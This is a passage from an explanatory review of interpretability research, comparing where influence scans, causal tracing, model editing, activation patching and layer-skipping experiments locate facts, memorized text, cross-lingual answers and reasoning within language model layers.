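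Hase and colleagues argue that finding where a running model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where to intervene, but they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others.

Later work has mostly supported the finding that tracing effects are only weakly related to editing success. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same weak relationship in more models, and proposes using the gradients for the old and new answers, instead of tracing, to choose which layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers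 was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded. Tracing, gradient attribution and switching off MLPs agreed closely in both models, so the low correlation in Dream was not due to a faulty tracing method.

The traced location can also change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the fact linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's phrasing. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule traced to layers 2 to 4 of GPT-J, while particular instances of the rule traced to layers 13 to 15. If anything, this reverses the scan's pattern, since the most concrete form of the rule peaked in the middle layers.

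A successful edit is weak evidence of where a behavior is located in a model, even when researchers edit the part they had identified. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output and selected the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

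Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. The best edits at 16 random heads often worked as well as those at the 16 chosen ones, and about as well as unrestricted fine-tuning. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Edits at five of these heads worked as well as fine-tuning, though none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. The original contrast between chosen and random heads had come from a poor editing method. The chosen heads did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special role, but controlling what the model writes does not depend on them.

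### Memorized labels and memorized text

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested an older view from image classification, that networks memorize unusual examples in their last few layers, and found little support for it. The influence scores for famous quotations seem to fit that older view, since they were concentrated in the upper layers of the 52-billion-parameter model.

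Maini and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which 10 percent of the labels were wrong, so the networks could fit those images only by memorizing them. The mislabeled images contributed about as much to each layer's gradient as all the correctly labeled images together, and no layer stood out. The researchers then replaced one layer at a time with its weights from earlier in training. Replacing the last layers had little effect on the memorized labels. The layers that mattered varied between networks and were mostly the same ones that mattered for correctly labeled images.

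Maini and colleagues next reset one layer of a trained network to its initial weights and retrained that layer on only the correctly labeled images, with every other layer frozen. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabeled images their memorized wrong labels. The mislabeled images had produced large gradients in each of these layers during the original training, but the network could reproduce nearly all the wrong labels without what that layer had learned from them. The study did not calculate influence scores, but its result suggests that a large gradient in a layer is not reliable evidence that the layer stores the memorized labels.

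At a finer scale, they found that changing around five neurons or channels, scattered over many layers, was often enough to undo a memorized label. They could also choose the location in advance by training with certain neurons active only for particular images. Switching those neurons off afterwards reduced accuracy on the mislabeled images from 99 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. So the location of a memory depends partly on the training procedure, not just on the task.

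In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) report language-model results that appear to contradict the scan. They found 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers, could continue word for word for 50 tokens. The gradients for these paragraphs were smaller overall than those for other text, but a larger share was in the lower layers. One attention head in layer 1 stood out and attended mainly to rare words.

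As a check, Stoehr and colleagues tried to make the model forget the paragraphs by training only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients for that goal. This worked at least as well as training all the weights, while training a random 0.1 percent did not work. However, small changes to the weights with the largest gradients affect the goal most by definition, so the test would probably have succeeded wherever in the network those weights were. Activation patching, which they also tried, pointed to other parts of the network.

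Lower layers can have larger gradients even when upper layers have more influence. If a training passage contains the same text as the query, their gradients are nearly the same, and each layer's term is roughly its squared gradient divided by its curvature. For example, a lower layer with a gradient of 2 and a curvature of 8 has a term of 0.5. An upper layer with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1 has half the gradient but a term of 1. The studies also differ in model size, and the scan left out the attention weights that Stoehr and colleagues found most striking.

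In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) offer another explanation, that the two studies looked at different kinds of memorized text. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages as not memorized, "guessed" or "recalled", using maps of the attention weights in three Pythia models. A guessed passage is one whose continuation is largely predictable from its opening, as in repetitive code. A recalled passage is one the model reproduces without such clues. They then worked out which layers' attention maps the classifiers had relied on.

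| Kind of passage | Most distinctive layers in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|
| Guessed | Lower, with a peak at layer 6 |
| Recalled | Upper, with a peak at the last layer |
| Not memorized | Intermediate |

Dentan and colleagues found that 54 percent of the passages in the GPT-Neo study were code, which would explain the study's emphasis on the lower layers. The opening of *Anna Karenina* is closer to recalled text, so the scan's upper-layer result fits their scheme. They also cite an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced word-for-word copying without much harm to the model's other abilities.

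This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The classifiers show which layers' attention patterns distinguish the three kinds of passage, but a pattern can be distinctive without being necessary for the copying. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose switching off attention separately for each kind. They also looked only at attention, whereas the scan scored only MLP weights, so their findings about the upper layers match but concern different components.

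### Answers that cross between languages

*Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model can answer a question correctly in English but get it wrong in another language. It introduces the Discriminative Alignment Index (DALI), which tests whether the model represents a question similarly in both languages.

DALI compares a model's internal states at a given layer for English and French versions of a story with two possible endings. The score is 1 if each English version is closer to its own French translation than to the French version with the other ending, and 0 otherwise. A stricter form of the score also requires the translations to be closer to each other than two different endings in the same language are.

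They applied these measures to 24 languages other than English and to three tasks: reading comprehension, choosing the end of a story, and commonsense reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions the model answered correctly in both English and the other language were usually better aligned than those it got right only in English. This held in 30 of 33 combinations of language, task and measure, though the difference was statistically significant in only 8. Alignment peaked in the middle layers.

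They then tested, on Llama 3.1 8B alone, whether activation patching with the English state could correct the error. For 148 reading questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian, they copied the English state into the Italian run, one layer at a time. Copying the state of the second-to-last token at layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9 percent of the answers.

Some of these corrections could have come from copying the answer letter. As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in the state from an unrelated English question whose correct answer had the same letter. Patching from the matching question corrected 41.2 percentage points more answers than the control did, so well over half of the effect depended on the question's content. Other languages showed a similar pattern.

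Even with this control, the experiment does not show that layer 14 caused the original errors. The patched state includes everything that the layers up to 14 have added to the running total, so the patch could repair a mistake made in layer 3. We can infer from the peak that by layer 14 the English run has computed the information needed to answer, and that the later layers of the Italian run can still use it. The best layer to patch also depends on the token. At the last token, the success rate rose steadily to almost 100 percent at the top of the network, where the patch replaces the Italian answer with the English one.

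Choenni, Garrette and Shutova (2023), in *How do languages influence each other?*, fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on 2,000 examples from each of five languages, for each of three text-classification tasks. They used TracIn, normalized for the size of the gradients, to find the 100 training examples that most supported each correct answer. Many of these examples were in a different language from the test question, even when the model had trained on the test language, and the model relied more on other languages as fine-tuning progressed. On a paraphrase task, retraining without the highest-scoring examples reduced the model's confidence in its answers.

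Choenni and colleagues show that training data in one language can affect answers in another, but they used gradients from the whole network and did not split the scores by layer. Ravisankar and colleagues show that a middle-layer state from one language can correct an answer in another. Together, these findings do not establish that the training data act through the middle layers, because a Spanish training example could improve French answers by changing lower layers, which would then send a better-aligned state to the middle. The studies also used different kinds of model, and the influence scores cover only fine-tuning.

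### Reasoning and the use of depth

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the scan's claim that middle layers handle abstraction. The researchers gave models short sequences that followed a pattern such as ABBA, using two separate vocabularies, so that "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" followed the same rule. They trained a classifier on sequences from one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer added to the running total, then tested it on the other vocabulary. The classifier did best in the middle layers, where individual words were also harder to identify.

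They also skipped layers while the model solved grade-school math problems, and found that skipping middle layers caused the largest changes in what later layers added. In Gemma 3 12B, they then ranked attention heads by whether the heads seemed to combine information or just preserve it. Removing the combining heads, which were most common in the middle layers, lowered accuracy the most. Removing random heads had a moderate effect, and removing the preserving heads had the least.

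Zhang and colleagues report the same general pattern in five models, but they ranked heads using activity from only ten problems per model. When they measured MLPs alone, the shift from preserving to combining information was gradual, and a clear peak in the middle layers appeared only after they added attention. The influence scan found its middle-layer peak for mathematics in MLP weights alone, so the two peaks may have different causes.

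Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used a nearly identical layer-skipping test, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, and described the network as having two halves. Layers in the first half gather information and build on one another's results. After a sharp change around the midpoint, most layers add much less to the running total and mainly refine the next-token prediction. Skipping a layer in the second half for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens.

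This fits poorly with a distinct middle stage, because the midpoint splits the middle third of the layers in two. Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that harder problems used more layers. One might expect them to if the network combined intermediate results at successive depths. However, the main experiments used only ten problems, and the layer-skipping test records the largest effect, so it is sensitive to unusual cases.

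The two studies agree that skipping upper layers has little effect on later layers. But Csordás and colleagues found that the upper layers mattered as much as the lower ones for predicting the current token, because they affect the output directly. A layer term includes this direct effect, whereas a test of how much one layer disturbs later ones mostly leaves it out. The scan could therefore find strong influence in the upper layers for a factual query even if later layers used almost nothing those layers computed.

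### How much agreement on "middle layers" is worth

The scan and the interventions agree most closely on translation and reasoning, where both point to the middle layers. They also agree on the upper layers for recalled text, if one accepts that guessing and recalling are different. They disagree most on simple facts, for which there is the most evidence from interventions.

The agreement partly depends on which layers each study calls "middle". Grosse and colleagues divided the network into equal thirds, so their middle layers run from 33 to 67 percent of the way up. Other researchers use "middle" more loosely.

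| Study | Finding | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Peak effect for facts in "middle" layers | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Hase and colleagues | Usual range for edits, "early-to-mid" | 4–9 of 28 | 14–32% |
| *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing* | Peak effect for instances of a rule | 13–15 of 28 | 46–54% |
| Ravisankar and colleagues | English states correct errors in Italian | 14–25 of 32 | 44–78% |

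The layer that Meng and colleagues identified is in the lower third of the network under the scan's definition. Grosse and colleagues cite this work to support their middle-layer result, but it identifies a different part of the network.

Even a real overlap could easily be a coincidence. With only three regions, two unrelated methods would agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is even more likely for anything abstract, because the layers most closely tied to particular words are at the two ends of the network. A third of a large network also contains billions of weights, so two processes could both occur there without sharing any of them.

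Two methods can also match on average without agreeing at all on individual cases. Meng and colleagues averaged the results of tracing and editing over many facts, and both pointed to a similar range of layers. Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact and found no relationship. So far, the scan and the interventions agree only on averages and broad types of query, and they were run on different models. A stronger test would take many queries in one model, find the layer where each query's influence peaks, and check whether patching or skipping that layer affects that query more than it affects the others.
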